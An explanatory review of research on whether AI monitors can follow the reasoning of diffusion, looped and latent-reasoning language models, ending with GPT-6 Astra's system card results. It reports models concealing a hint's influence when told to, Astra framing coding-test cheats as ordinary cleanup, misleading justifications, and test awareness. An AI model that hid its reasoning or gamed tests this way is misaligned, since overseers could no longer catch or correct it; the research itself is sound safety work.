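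The developers made DiffusionGemma by further training an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, so the two are unusually easy to compare. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), DiffusionGemma generates 1,479 tokens a second on a single chip, while Gemma 4 generates 303 even with a standard method for speeding it up. But DiffusionGemma is less capable. On AIME 2026, a test of competition mathematics, it scored 69.1 and Gemma 4 scored 88.3. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 73.2 and Gemma 4 scored 82.3. In the launch post, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), Google recommends Gemma 4 for applications that need the highest quality. When a chip serves about 32 requests at once, ordinary models start to produce more text in total than DiffusionGemma, so a company with many users has less reason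 to switch.

### A depth of 28.6 times or 1.1 times

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the opaque serial depth of both models for texts of 256,000 tokens. They treated the prompt and the finished text as readable, and did the calculation for DiffusionGemma twice, with different assumptions about the states between steps.

| Model | Can people read the states between steps? | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
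|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | (no such states) | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | no | 608,016 | 28.6 times |
| DiffusionGemma | yes | 23,571 | 1.1 times |

The longest hidden path runs through all 48 steps if nobody can read these states, but the count restarts at every step if people can. The two results imply that each extra step adds (608,016 − 23,571) ÷ 47 = 12,435 operations. In practice, the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps. The same arithmetic then gives a bound of about 160,000 to 210,000 operations, roughly 8 to 10 times that of Gemma 4.

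The ratios are approximate because they compare upper bounds. For mixture-of-experts models, the software also counts the work of sorting tokens by expert, which makes the computation more efficient but isn't part of the model's reasoning. This probably explains why Gemma 4 26B A4B has a higher bound than the larger Gemma 4 31B, at 13,750.

DiffusionGemma has a higher opaque depth than Gemma 4, but it does less work in sequence. To write 256 tokens, Gemma 4 runs through its layers 256 times and produces a readable token each time. DiffusionGemma runs through them about 12 times, though more of that work may be hidden.

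### Testing whether the states are readable

Each self-conditioning vector is an average of token embeddings, so it should be possible to translate it back into tokens. To test this, Engels and colleagues restricted the vectors in two ways. One kept the probabilities of only the eight most likely tokens at each position, and the other kept only probabilities of at least 3%. Both times, they spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10, and thousands of others share the last 0.05. The 3% rule keeps the first three probabilities and erases any information in the differences between the others.

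Engels and colleagues report that the model did as well with either restriction as without one on tests of coding, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. A follow-up study, *Does DiffusionGemma Do Latent Reasoning?* (2026), instead describes a significant drop in performance from keeping only the top tokens. When the follow-up team repeated the experiment, the restricted model often got stuck on one token. The team then allowed up to 96 steps and made the model more cautious about which tokens to keep. Performance then largely held up, even when each vector kept only its most likely token. The model therefore doesn't seem to need the rest of the vector for these problems, although the extra steps may have partly made up for the loss.

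A list of tokens could still be meaningless to a reader, so Engels and colleagues ran the model on 800 prompts from real users and checked whether the tokens in the vectors were guesses at the finished text. They counted a token as a guess if it matched the final token, or one of that token's 50 nearest neighbours, at the same position or up to ten positions away. Under the 3% rule, more than 85% of tokens passed even in the earliest steps. With 21 positions and 51 acceptable tokens at each, at most 1,071 tokens in a vocabulary of about 262,000 could pass, so a token picked at random would pass no more than about 0.4% of the time. Common words would pass more often.

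The top-eight rule gave worse results, especially in later steps. Once the model is nearly certain of one token, the other seven are mostly noise, but Engels and colleagues could not rule out that they contain hidden reasoning. The 3% rule is therefore better evidence for the figure of 1.1. However, both rules keep the exact probabilities of the remaining tokens, and the model could in principle use those probabilities to carry information that a list of tokens wouldn't show.

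The follow-up study found a few cases in which less likely tokens affected the outcome. In one, the model had to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet, and it was about to answer "G, J". The researchers raised the probability of H in the vector but left G as the most likely letter, and the second letter changed from J to K. Similar experiments with multiplication had no significant effect. In the letter task and another involving palindromes, a person could see the competing options by listing the likely tokens. The researchers found no reasoning in the vectors that was both complex and unreadable.

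They also found that probes trained on Gemma 4 to detect 56 concepts mostly worked on DiffusionGemma, as did steering vectors. DiffusionGemma keeps the residual stream that these tools need.

### Readable states and unclear reasoning

Engels and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of transparency. A model has variable transparency if people can understand snapshots of its computation, and algorithmic transparency if they can use those snapshots to work out how it reached its answer. Opaque serial depth and the tests on the vectors concern only variable transparency. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose canvas reads "The answer is 8" at one step and "The answer is 7" at the next. Anyone can read both sentences, but no one can tell from them why the answer changed.

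In an ordinary model, each token can depend only on earlier ones, and the written reasoning often follows the order in which a person would work. In DiffusionGemma, any token within a canvas can influence any other at the next step. In one example, Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, giving the answer before the reasoning. An ordinary model would have to commit to an answer before it wrote any reasoning. At step 3, DiffusionGemma was split about equally between a version of the text with a single-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer, which the researchers call sequence smearing. At step 4 it favoured 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8.

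The follow-up study also found that on easy problems, DiffusionGemma tended to settle on the answer before the reasoning that supposedly led to it, and replacing parts of that reasoning with random tokens rarely changed the answer. On harder problems, the answer usually came later and depended more on the reasoning. The finished text can look the same in both cases, so a monitor would need a record of the denoising steps to tell them apart.

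DiffusionGemma also settles its layout early. After one step of writing a two-sentence explanation of photosynthesis, it gave a probability of nearly 1 to the text ending by position 55, and the final version had 50 tokens. When writing code, it often settled the main logic before the variables and comments that appear above it. Sometimes it predicted that a word such as "bracket" would appear before settling where, and spread the word's probability over many neighbouring positions (token smearing).

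In another example, which matters more for monitoring, the researchers asked for a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In a sequence such as 5, 8, 13, 21, the model needs the 13 to calculate the 21 but must not leave the 3 in its answer. DiffusionGemma often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor that sees only the finished text would miss a step that the answer depended on. The prompt asked for this replacement, though, and nobody has measured how often the model erases a working step without being asked.

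Even a complete record of DiffusionGemma's steps can't show the order of tokens that the model accepted together, or which of them influenced the others. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded when the model first accepted each token in 600 pieces of text and compared this order with the order of the words. They used a correlation that is 1 for strict left-to-right writing and 0 for no relation. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.60 for mathematics, code, facts and open-ended prompts, and about zero for structured data in the JSON format. On average, the model accepted between 6 and 26 tokens at once, depending on the task.

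In a summary of their work, *How Transparent Is DiffusionGemma and Why It Matters* (2026), Engels and colleagues say they now understand some of the model's methods but still consider it less algorithmically transparent than ordinary models.

### Comparing how well monitors do

Engels and colleagues also ran OpenAI's public monitorability tests on both models and scored the results with g-mean². A monitor that read the full responses did about equally well on each model.

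The comparison covers only six of the 12 tests. The researchers left out five because at least one model hardly reacted to the prompt change that the test relies on. They left out another, on lying about a task the model couldn't complete, because DiffusionGemma never lied. Three of the remaining tests measure whether a monitor can detect the influence of a hint, one covers agreement with a user's moral opinion, and two check whether the reasoning shows which theorem the model used. None involves sabotage, cheating on code or deliberate underperformance.

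The models also differ in ways that could affect the scores. DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 on every test. OpenAI had found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so this should have made DiffusionGemma harder to monitor. But DiffusionGemma is also less capable, which may have made it easier to monitor. The researchers could not control the length of the reasoning, and they did not match the models for capability.

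A more serious limit is that the responses ran over many canvases. DiffusionGemma averages about 4,000 tokens per response on standard benchmarks, or roughly 16 canvases. Each finished canvas becomes fixed text that the model reads when it writes the next one, as an ordinary model reads its earlier output. Reasoning that takes more than 256 tokens therefore still has to pass through the text, and the tests provide little evidence about what happens inside one canvas.

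### Why the result may not carry over

Engels and colleagues attribute much of DiffusionGemma's transparency to specific design choices. The model has to turn its predictions into probabilities over tokens before passing them to the next step, which keeps the vectors it passes close to the embeddings of real words. An architecture that passed raw activations instead would not have this constraint, and translating them into tokens might fail.

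Training also affects whether people can read the states between diffusion steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect these states to be readable if training applies one step at a time and rewards only resemblance to human text. If training runs several steps before scoring the result, it also rewards intermediate states for being useful to later steps, whether or not people can read them. DiffusionGemma's first training stage meets this condition, but its second does not. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the second stage used reinforcement learning on text generated over many steps, which raised the average score on a science test and a coding test by 10 points and roughly quadrupled the number of tokens produced per pass.

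The vectors were still mostly readable after this stage, which is somewhat reassuring. But Engels and colleagues did not compare the model before and after it, and they warn that extensive reinforcement learning based on results could make such vectors much harder to read. The developers have a reason to continue this training because, according to the technical report, more of it kept making the model faster even after its scores stopped improving.

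Monitoring the states would also take more compute. A monitor that read only the most likely token at each position would read 256 × 12 = 3,072 tokens for a typical canvas, 12 times as many as in the finished text. Monitoring the states would matter more with larger canvases, because a model could complete a long piece of reasoning before any of it became fixed text. Engels and colleagues propose testing monitorability on problems that DiffusionGemma can solve in fewer than 256 tokens, which would show how much a monitor misses when all the reasoning happens on one canvas.

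## Looped and latent-reasoning models: controlled tests of monitoring

Looped transformers and latent chain-of-thought models feed activation vectors directly back into the network. Unlike DiffusionGemma, they don't first convert these vectors into probabilities over tokens, so a long computation may never be expressed in words. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the alarm that followed a press report about the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

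Two studies of small open models provide most of the controlled evidence. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, added loops to models that still write out their reasoning. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, studied models that do not write out their reasoning and tested what a monitor could use instead.

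### Running the same layers several times

An ordinary transformer sends each token's activations through its layers once. A looped transformer sends them through some or all of its layers several times, with the same weights each time, before it outputs a token:

effective depth = fixed layers + loops × looped layers

Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, an open model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally runs all of them four times, so its effective depth is 4 × 48 = 192 layers. Other designs loop only the middle layers. A model with four layers that run once and eight that run ten times would have an effective depth of 4 + 10 × 8 = 84 layers.

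Looping lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down, but usually there is still a limit. After the last loop the model must output a token, and the count of opaque serial depth restarts from that token. Ouro's reasoning models still write thousands of tokens on hard problems.

Some memory-saving methods could remove the limit. Normally, the first loop at one token reads only its own keys and values from earlier tokens. If all the loops share one set of keys and values, the first loop can read a result that the last loop computed at an earlier token. A hidden chain of reasoning can then continue from token to token, regardless of which tokens the model outputs. Korbak and colleagues' argument that long reasoning has to pass through the text would no longer apply.

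The states between loops are partly readable. Zhang (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, notes that the model's output step can turn the state after each loop into a prediction of the next token. Choosing tokens by contrasting an early prediction with the final one raised Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 61.9% to 73.3%. It also let models run half as many loops without falling below their original scores, which would reduce the hidden depth. An observer could use the same predictions to see at which loop the predicted token changes. But each prediction covers only one token and doesn't show the steps that led to it.

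### Replacing written steps with vectors

Latent chain of thought changes what happens between the question and the answer. In models such as Coconut, the process is:

1. The model reads the question and a marker that starts the reasoning.
2. Instead of choosing a token, it takes the activation vector from its final layer and uses it as the next input, sometimes after a simple transformation.
3. It repeats this for a set number of steps.
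4. After a second marker, it writes the answer in ordinary tokens.

If John writes 20 pages a day, how many days will three 400-page books take him? A model with explicit reasoning might write "3\*400=1200" and "1200/20=60" before answering 60. A latent model outputs only "The answer is 60". In a 16-layer model, six latent steps add 6 × 16 = 96 layers to the longest chain of computation that does not pass through written text.

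A looped model repeats its layers for every token but can still write out its reasoning for a monitor to read. With a latent-reasoning model, the monitor has only the question and the answer, unless it can also use the model's activations.

### What developers gain

Looping makes a model deeper without adding weights to store, but running a layer again takes as much computation as running a new one. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benefit for large mixture-of-experts models is unclear when the comparison holds computation fixed. The gains from extra loops shrink quickly and can turn into losses, partly because the routers keep choosing the same experts in every loop. Earlier work therefore usually settled on two loops. The paper proposes a separate router for each loop, among other changes, to make further loops worthwhile.

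Latent reasoning is faster than written reasoning because a few vectors replace text that can run to thousands of tokens, but it is currently somewhat less accurate. Ferreira and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter model on arithmetic word problems. Its accuracy was 25.5% with no reasoning, about 56% with six latent steps and 61.9% with written reasoning, so the latent steps gave more than four fifths of the improvement that written reasoning did.

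Both designs may also let a model do more without a written chain of thought. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports that some architectural changes improve this capability. The pseudonymous draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, names looping as one of them.

### Adding loops to Ouro

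Wang and colleagues tested two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, because users can change the number of loops in these models without retraining. They ran each model with four, six and eight loops. The weights stay the same, so varying the loops isolates the effect of depth better than any comparison between different models.

In five of the eight tasks, covering logic, science, engineering, health and safety, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess. In the other three, it included a fact or preference that should affect the answer. The monitor, a language model from Alibaba, read the chain of thought and judged whether the model had openly relied on this cue. The score comes from MonitorBench, an earlier set of monitoring tests, and resembles the one that Guan and colleagues use for hints:

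monitorability score = share of correct answers the monitor flags ÷ smallest share that the cue must explain, up to a maximum of 1

For example, the smaller model with eight loops solved 13% of the logic problems without the guess, and 49% with the guess and an instruction to conceal its influence. The guess must therefore explain at least 36 of those 49 points, or 73% of the correct answers. A monitor that flagged 30% of those correct answers would score 0.30 ÷ 0.73, or about 41%. (Wang and colleagues calculate the score for each question and then average.) The score does not penalize false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would get 100%.

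The table shows the scores, in percent, when the instructions told the model to conceal the cue.

| Task | 1.4B, 4 loops | 1.4B, 6 loops | 1.4B, 8 loops | 2.6B, 4 loops | 2.6B, 6 loops | 2.6B, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 65.2 | 41.8 | 73.6 | 79.3 | 57.9 |
| Science | 40.8 | 33.3 | 23.6 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 43.8 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 47.6 | 43.6 | 47.1 | 50.8 | 43.1 |
| Health | 39.4 | 54.7 | 59.3 | 39.3 | 38.0 | 32.9 |
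| Safety | 10.0 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 19.7 | 15.2 | 19.7 |
| Law | 93.2 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 92.8 | 92.0 | 90.3 |
| Knowledge | 92.2 | 93.2 | 89.1 | 93.9 | 95.9 | 92.0 |
| Preference | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 95.8 | 96.6 | 97.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that more loops reduced monitorability on logic, science and engineering but left it roughly stable on the other five tasks. The smaller model fits this conclusion better, although its health score rose by 20 points. The larger model's scores on logic, science and engineering rose slightly at six loops before falling at eight. The stable tasks are also less informative than they appear, because three had scores near 100% throughout and the safety scores were too low to fall much further.

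Without the concealment instruction, the smaller model's logic score fell only from 75.3% to 64.6% between four and eight loops, and the larger model's barely changed. The instruction had almost no effect on the smaller model's score at four loops but lowered it by 23 points at eight. The extra loops seem to have made the model better at keeping the cue out of its reasoning when asked to, which matters more for safety than a change in its ordinary writing. A second instruction, which warned the model about a monitor, produced a smaller drop on logic, from 66.7% to 56.9%.

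### Possible explanations for the drop

Shorter reasoning doesn't seem to explain the smaller model's result on the logic problems, because it wrote slightly more with eight loops than with four. The larger model's reasoning on these problems did get about 16% shorter. Across all the tasks, models and concealment instructions, changes in the score had no significant correlation with changes in reasoning length or accuracy. This is weak evidence against a link, because the comparison has only 32 points, many of them from tasks where the score hardly changed.

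Wang and colleagues also read the reasoning. In one logic problem, the model with four loops openly worked towards the user's guess and mentioned details of it 22 times. With six loops, it used the guess to check its own work. With eight, it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess. The extra loops may have let the model solve some problems without using the guess, leaving it nothing to report. But this can't explain most of the drop, because the smaller model still solved only 13% of the logic problems without help.

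A more serious doubt is whether the extra loops gave the model more hidden reasoning. Without the cue, the smaller model's average accuracy over the eight tasks was 27.0% with four loops and 28.1% with eight. The larger model's rose from 34.7% to 36.7%. The usual worry about looping is that it lets a model solve harder problems silently, but doubling the loops added almost no ability here. Four loops is also Ouro's default, so running six or eight is outside its normal use and may disrupt its behaviour in other ways. For instance, the smaller model often gave a bare answer at eight loops even when the prompt asked for an explanation. Its chain of thought still discussed the user's preference openly, but the score of a monitor that read only the final answers fell from 46% to 3% on the preference task, even though the model had not been instructed to conceal anything.

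The samples are also small. The logic task has 50 questions, each model answered each question four times, and the scores use only the questions on which the cue helped at all three depths. The large drop on logic is good evidence that depth can affect monitorability in this model, but we can't infer much from it about the size of the effect in other models.

### Comparing a looped model with ordinary ones

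Wang and colleagues then compared another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models. Nanbeige runs its 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. Two of the ordinary models are similar to it in number of parameters, two in number of layers, and two in effective depth. The scores are averages over the eight tasks.

| Condition | Nanbeige4.2-3B | Six ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
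| No extra instruction | 81.4% | 66.1% to 76.9% |
| Instruction to conceal the cue | 78.8% | 66.2% to 79.3% |
| Warning about a monitor | 95.2% | 79.1% to 93.5% |

Nanbeige was at or near the top each time, so looping does not by itself make a model hard to monitor. But Nanbeige is only one looped model, and its effective depth is lower than that of GLM-4.7-Flash, an ordinary 47-layer model in the comparison. The result has little bearing on a model like Ouro-2.6B, which has an effective depth of 192. The models also differ in training data, further training, attention design and ability, any of which could hide or mimic an effect of looping.

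The warning about a monitor raised the average score of all seven models. Wang and colleagues suggest that models often discuss the instruction in their reasoning, which makes their reliance on the cue easier to detect. A model could therefore get a high score because it is bad at hiding that reliance, and a more capable model might not reveal it this way.

Few other looped models are suitable for such tests. Wang and colleagues tried Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that loops its middle layers, but it rarely used the cue and did not reliably follow instructions. They also cite a September 2026 post by Nick Kuhn and two co-authors that, according to its title, found deep recurrent models less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting. A stronger test would compare how much of their reasoning a looped and an ordinary model reveal when both are trained on the same data and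 matched for ability.

### Monitoring a model that writes no reasoning

Ferreira and colleagues started from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and compared four versions of it. One answers immediately and another writes out its reasoning. The remaining two reason in six latent vectors, after different training:

- CODI trains a single model in two roles. As teacher, it learns to write the reasoning and the answer. As student, it learns to reach the answer through latent vectors. Training also rewards the student for having the same activations as the teacher just before the answer.
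- SIM-CoT adds a decoder, a second model that learns to reconstruct each written step from the matching latent vector. This gives every vector a specific step to represent, and developers can keep the decoder to translate the vectors later.

The monitors had to detect whether a hint had changed the model's answer. In each hint, the user suggested the correct answer, and a case counted as positive only if the model gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. The original models used the hints inconsistently. CODI's accuracy on word problems fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the user suggested the correct answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all four versions to rely on hints, and saved copies during training that relied on them to different degrees.

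The researchers tested several ways to monitor the models. One was a text monitor, a language model trained on labelled examples of the question and whatever the monitored model wrote. For latent models, the researchers could also give the text monitor a translation of the vectors. This came either from SIM-CoT's decoder or from the logit lens, which applies the model's usual output step to each vector and lists the most likely tokens. Another method was a probe, which uses the model's activations at the answer instead of text.

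The table gives approximate average AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The translations are from the logit lens. The word problems come from the GSM8k dataset, and the multiple-choice common-sense questions come from the ECQA dataset.

| Type of reasoning | Word problems: text | Word problems: text and translation | Word problems: probe | Common sense: text | Common sense: text and translation | Common sense: probe |
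|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 0.92 | n/a | 0.91 | 0.68 | n/a | 0.81 |
| Latent (CODI) | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| None | 0.87 | n/a | 0.91 | 0.71 | n/a | 0.94 |

On word problems, the text monitor did better when the reasoning was written, but translations or probes closed most of the gap for the latent models. On common-sense questions, written reasoning gave no advantage. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written or latent.

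The researchers explain the difference between the tasks by how often the written reasoning contradicts the answer. In one word problem, the model calculated 80 and then answered 60, as the hint suggested. Such contradictions appeared in 79% of cases where the hint had changed the answer and in 4% of the others. For common-sense questions, the figures were 26% and 7%. The first figure is lower there because a model can usually find a plausible reason for any option. When they created contradictions by swapping in reasoning from other questions, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

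The contradictions are probably due partly to the training, which taught a small model to repeat the hint regardless of its own working. A more capable model might adjust its working to match the hint, in which case the advantage of written reasoning on word problems would shrink too.

On word problems, the decoder produced equations that were repetitive and often wrong, such as "198+100=278". On common-sense questions, it repeated the same uninformative pattern beginning with "People". The logit lens did better on word problems, often showing numbers from the calculation, but it was no more useful on common-sense questions. Training each vector to represent a readable step therefore didn't guarantee a readable translation.

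The common-sense results are also a weak test of latent reasoning, because the model with no reasoning was the most accurate of the four on those questions. Earlier studies found that removing the latent vectors didn't reduce accuracy on this kind of task. If the vectors have little effect on the model's answers, a monitor can't learn much from translating them.

### What a successful probe shows

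A high probe score shows that the activations contain information that predicts the behaviour on the questions tested, but that information may come from the question instead of the reasoning. In Ferreira and colleagues' most hint-dependent models, a hint changed the answer mainly when the model couldn't have solved the question alone. A monitor could therefore do well by judging how hard the question is. This may be why the text monitor scored 0.87 on word problems for the model with no reasoning, even though the monitor saw only the question and the answer. The researchers did not test a monitor that saw the question alone, so it is unclear how much of the probes' success also comes from the question.

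Fatima's *When Depth Adds Nothing* shows how much this control can matter. Fatima used reinforcement learning to train a looped model with only 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input sometimes leaked a way to get the reward. Probes on the activations achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.0 at every loop, but probes on the input alone also scored 1.0, as did probes on the model before the reinforcement learning. A single yes-or-no value for whether the leak was present scored 0.99. The probes had detected the opportunity to cheat, about which the loops added no information, so their perfect score was not evidence that they had found a plan to exploit the leak.

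Even a probe that passes this control may fail on new material. When Ferreira and colleagues tested the probes on a different set of word problems, the scores fell by at most 0.05. On a different set of questions about social situations, the score for CODI's probe fell from 0.91 to 0.74, and the score for SIM-CoT's fell from 0.78 to 0.53, which is almost chance. The score for the probe of the model with written reasoning fell only from 0.81 to 0.76. These results suggest that latent reasoning can make probes less reliable outside their training conditions, at least on some tasks.

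A probe also needs labelled examples of the behaviour it should detect. Ferreira and colleagues could label every case by running the model again without the hint, but nobody has such examples for a kind of misbehaviour they haven't thought of. Written reasoning can be monitored without them. On word problems, a language model with no special training scored 0.88 by reading the reasoning and judging whether the hint had influenced it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, argues in an issue brief that interpretability methods could eventually match or exceed this kind of monitoring but don't yet do so. It also argues that developers should count the harm to such monitoring as a significant drawback of latent-reasoning architectures.

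## GPT-6 Astra: a leading model that became harder to monitor

The looped models in those controlled tests had a few billion parameters at most. In September 2026 the same worry arose about one of the most capable models in the world, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra was considerably harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers disagree about how much of the difference comes from Astra's architecture and whether competitors will now hide more of their models' reasoning.

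### The report about looping and OpenAI's reply

Two days before Astra's release on September 3, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said that the model uses recurrent depth, also called looping. Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that OpenAI had looped only part of the architecture, to make the model more efficient. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI’s upcoming Astra model uses a looping technique* (2026), a summary of the original report, OpenAI had also capped its use of looping to keep the chain of thought legible.

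Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exist in the AI industry". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the reporting was confused, and that the computation-graph depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Both statements appear in the guide *What Is a Looped Transformer?*

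Computation-graph depth is the number of operations on the longest path through a network. Opaque serial depth is the same count for only the stretches of computation that can't be read. If GPT-4 had 100 layers (an invented figure), a limit of twice its depth would be 200. A model with 40 layers that run once and 40 that run three times would have an effective depth of 40 + 3 × 40 = 160, which is within the limit. Running the looped layers five times would give 240, which exceeds it. The limit is modest compared with Ouro, which by default is four times as deep as it would be without loops.

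But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Pachocki's figure doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than the model it replaced. If GPT-5.6 Sol had an effective depth of 60 layers, an Astra with 160 would be about 2.7 times as deep. The figure also doesn't rule out looping that carries hidden computation from one token to the next, unless Pachocki's count includes paths between tokens.

### Scores for three kinds of monitor

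OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, reports results on the monitorability tests that Guan and colleagues designed. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, varied what it could see, and compared the g-mean² scores of Astra and Sol at similar lengths of reasoning.

| What the monitor sees besides the task | Astra's average score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
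|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for longer reasoning |
| Actions and answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Astra scores higher than Sol on actions but lower overall, apparently because its reasoning gives monitors less evidence. Monitors that can read the reasoning do much better than monitors limited to actions, so much of the evidence seems to come from the reasoning. Only part of the improvement on actions is real. On two tests, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the information that had influenced them, which helps an overseer. On two others, OpenAI traced the difference to mistakes the monitor made about Sol.

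Most of the drop in the first row comes from short reasoning. Astra writes less than Sol, often leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs, and more often writes nothing or almost nothing. Shorter reasoning can lower the average detection rate even if both models are equally easy to monitor at any given length. Suppose a monitor catches 50% of misbehaviour when the reasoning is short and 80% when it is long. If Sol's reasoning is long in 80% of cases, the monitor catches 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% of its misbehaviour. If Astra's is long in 40% of cases, the monitor catches 62%.

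On three of the tests, including one for sabotage and one for cheating on impossible coding tasks, the gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer reasoning traces of equal length. This did not happen on two other tests, one for destructive actions and one for whether a patient's stated opinion had influenced the model's answer to a health question. In the health test, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, so the monitor could not detect the influence.

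Astra was harder to monitor than Sol on the coding tasks, even when comparing short chains of thought of equal length. Astra tended to describe cheating workarounds as ordinary code cleanup, whereas Sol more openly described them as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI considers this consistent with more motivated reasoning, in which a model produces respectable reasons for what it was going to do anyway, but not clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

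Comparing the models at equal length helps find the cause, but it makes Astra look better than it would in ordinary use, where users choose a level of reasoning effort rather than a number of tokens. At medium effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test. If length is the main problem, a developer could recover some monitorability by having the model reason for longer, though answers would be slower and more expensive. That would do little for cases like the patient's opinion, where the longer text was also misleading.

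### Control over the chain of thought

A chain of thought is easier to monitor if it is a by-product of solving the problem, and less trustworthy if the model can alter it and still reach the answer. In March 2026, OpenAI introduced CoT-Control, a set of tests for this ability. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain relevant words. The controllability score is the share of tasks on which the model follows the instruction.

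Long reasoning is harder to control than short reasoning, because there are more places to slip. A model could therefore score higher just by writing less, and Astra does write less. To remove this effect, OpenAI compared chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Share of chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
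| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra led on all three question sets that OpenAI reported and for all eight types of instruction. In one example, the models had to solve a physics problem while alternating capital and small letters throughout their reasoning. All three got the answer right. GPT-5.5 spent much of its text discussing whether to obey and then reasoned normally. Sol switched mostly to symbols, apparently to avoid having to alternate letters, and still failed to comply. Astra wrote a short, correct derivation in alternating letters from the first word.

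In another example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked for the official known by a certain nickname. It described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. A model can recall a name without any written working, so the description didn't replace any working Astra needed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal the reasoning a hard problem requires inside unrelated text. For now, its control over the text therefore matters most on tasks it could do without written working.

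The tests also measure how well a model follows a user's instruction, not whether it tends to deceive. A model with perfect control might never use it to evade a monitor. When OpenAI pushed the models to avoid detection in adversarial tests, Astra succeeded more often than Sol, but rarely against a specialised monitor with access to everything Astra did.

### What Astra can do without writing

OpenAI also tested Astra with reasoning switched off, a setting it does not plan to offer to customers. Astra could do far more in this setting than earlier models, including on tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. Such tasks matter because the model cannot work through the problem in its answer or in calls to other software instead.

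The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured the same ability as a time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. According to OpenAI, the institute's results suggest that the no-CoT time horizon may have grown about tenfold.

This kind of estimate is uncertain because the test problems, or close copies of them, may have been in the training data. A model could then recall an answer instead of working it out, which would make its ability to solve problems silently look greater than it is. Tests that require an immediate answer are especially vulnerable because there is no written working to help distinguish recalled answers from calculated ones. OpenAI's own tests also found a large increase, so the direction of the change is better established than its size.

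If Astra could do longer tasks without writing out its reasoning, monitoring that reasoning would offer less protection, because fewer harmful tasks would require Astra to reason in writing. This would be true even if Astra had no control over what it wrote.

### Whether better behaviour makes up for weaker monitoring

OpenAI released Astra because it considered the model better aligned than Sol. In one of its tests, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff with each model. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

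The monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and Astra's reveals less, so Astra could have received fewer flags without behaving any better. This would explain the whole difference only if the monitor caught Astra's misbehaviour less than half as often as Sol's (34 ÷ 73 = 0.47). That is possible, but it would be a larger decline than most of the monitorability results imply.

OpenAI's check on whether the models knew they were being tested has a similar problem, because it detects only suspicions that a model wrote down. Astra expressed such a suspicion in its reasoning on 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had done so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

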